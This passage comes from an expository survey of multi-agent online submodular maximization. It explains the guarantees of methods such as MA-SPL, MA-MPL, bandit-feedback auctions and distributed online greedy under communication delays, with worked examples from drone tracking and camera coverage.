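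This happens in real tracking tasks, where several drones measure their distance to the same target from different angles. Zhang and colleagues measure how far such a function is from submodular using α, the largest number up to 1 such that an action's gain on a small set is always at least α times its gain on a larger one. MA-SPL and MA-MPL then guarantee 1 − e^(−α). In the sensor example, α is at most 1/1.8, or about 0.56, so the guarantee is at most 43%.

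They also proved a guarantee based on the submodularity ratio γ and a number β, the factor by which the summed losses from removing several actions separately can exceed the loss from removing them all together. For a submodular function, the sum never exceeds the joint loss. The guarantee is γ²(1 − e^(−φ))/φ, where φ = β(1 − γ) + γ². With γ = 0.5 and β = 2, it is about 14% for any number of agents. The guarantee they cite for ordinary greedy choice with separate menus shrinks as the team grows, and is 2.4% for γ = 0.5 and 20 agents.

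Methods that depend on the multilinear extension rely on the one-draw-per-agent lemma, whose proof does not cover such functions because it requires submodularity. Zhang and colleagues instead define expected welfare directly in terms of one draw per agent, so their method needs no conversion at the end.

In a second simulation, 20 agents measured their distances to 30 drifting targets, and welfare was the reduction in a lower bound on the total variance of the position estimates. Computing α exactly would take exponential time, so Zhang and colleagues ran MA-SPL with ten assumed values from 0.1 to 1. It performed best with the lowest value and worst with the highest. MA-MPL, which doesn't need α, outperformed MA-SPL at every value. Both methods did much better than random movement, which was the only outside baseline because no earlier online method had a guarantee for this kind of function.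 The test therefore shows that the agents learned something useful, but not how much better they could have done.

### Seeing only what the chosen actions earned

The methods above let an agent work out afterwards what its other actions would have added. A drone with a narrow field of view often can't do this, because it learns nothing about places where it didn't look. In this setting, called bandit feedback, an agent sees only the value of the actions it took.

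Pokhriyal and colleagues faced this problem in the welfare setting. Their auctioneer experiments with divisions of items and then commits to one, and the regret of T^(2/3) comes from balancing the losses in these two stages. If the auctioneer tries η divisions m times each, experimenting loses at most ηm. The error in each estimated value falls as 1/√m, so committing to a slightly wrong division loses an amount proportional to T/√m. The total loss is smallest when m grows as (T/η)^(2/3), and both losses then grow as T^(2/3).

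Continuous greedy works with noisy values, but the errors add up. If every estimate of a bidder's value is within ε of the truth, the final loss is at most (4MN + 2M)·ε for M bidders and N items. For three bidders and ten items, an error of 0.001 can lead to a loss of up to 0.126, on a scale where total welfare is at most 1. A central auctioneer chooses every division, although Pokhriyal and colleagues describe the agents as not communicating. The algorithm as written records each bidder's value separately, although the sum would be enough. The researchers ran no experiments, and the guarantee assumes that the average value of each division never changes.

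### Acting before the messages arrive

Sequential greedy methods become slow when messages have to pass from agent to agent. Bandit sequential greedy (BSG), a version of OSG for bandit feedback, can take time that grows as the fifth power of the number of agents. Xu and Tzoumas (2026), in *Distributed Online Submodular Maximization under Communication Delays*, proposed a method in which all agents act at once and learn from messages that arrive later.

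In distributed online greedy (DOG), each agent draws an action from its current probabilities and broadcasts it, and other agents relay the message. Once an agent has received the actions of every agent whose messages can reach it, it computes its marginal gain given those actions and updates its probabilities. In a line of ten agents, an agent at one end must wait for the message from the other end to cross nine links. In a connected network, the agents are in effect playing a basic utility game with no-regret learning, as in the work of Blum and colleagues, except that their feedback is delayed.

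If every agent's messages eventually reach every other agent, DOG achieves 1/(1 + c) in the long run. Otherwise the guarantee falls by c/(1 + c) times the unseen overlap, which is the value that each agent's action duplicates from agents whose messages don't reach it, summed over the team. Suppose ten cameras could together watch 100 targets, c is 1, and each camera duplicates two targets watched by cameras whose messages don't reach it. The guarantee is then 50 − 10 = 40 targets. With no links, the bound becomes 1 − c, which is zero for pure coverage. Gharesifard and Smith's argument for isolated agents gives a stronger guarantee in that case, since learners that each find their best single action still achieve 1/n.

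The proof needs a condition beyond submodularity. The amount by which one set of actions reduces the gain of a new action must not increase when further actions are present. Coverage functions satisfy this because the reduction is the weight of the elements that the new action shares with the first set, and further actions can only lower that weight by already covering some of those elements. The couriers with two parcels violate the condition. One courier's presence doesn't reduce the gain of another when they are the only two, but it reduces that gain from 1 to 0 when a third is already there.

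Delay slows learning only modestly. If each agent has k actions and earns at most 1 per round, the average shortfall is on the order of n·√((k + d)/T), where d is now the longest delay in rounds. Ten agents with 24 actions each need about 330,000 rounds in a line to reduce the shortfall to 0.1, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, compared with 250,000 in a complete network. Each round in the line also takes longer, because messages that must cross nine links would pile up if rounds were shorter. If the delay grows in proportion to the team, doubling the number of agents can multiply DOG's total time by up to 16, compared with 32 for BSG. If the delay is fixed, doubling the number of agents multiplies DOG's time by about four.

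Agents can learn faster still if they use information only from their immediate neighbours, as in ActSel, an earlier method by Xu and Tzoumas. However, this leaves more of the overlap in their coverage undetected.

DOG's benchmark is the best joint choice that stays the same in every round, which is weaker than the benchmark for OSG and MA-SPL. If a target moves back and forth between two places, a camera pointed at one of them would match DOG's benchmark but see the target only half as often as a camera that followed it. Xu and Tzoumas report no simulations or robot tests, so their comparisons with BSG and ActSel concern only worst-case bounds.
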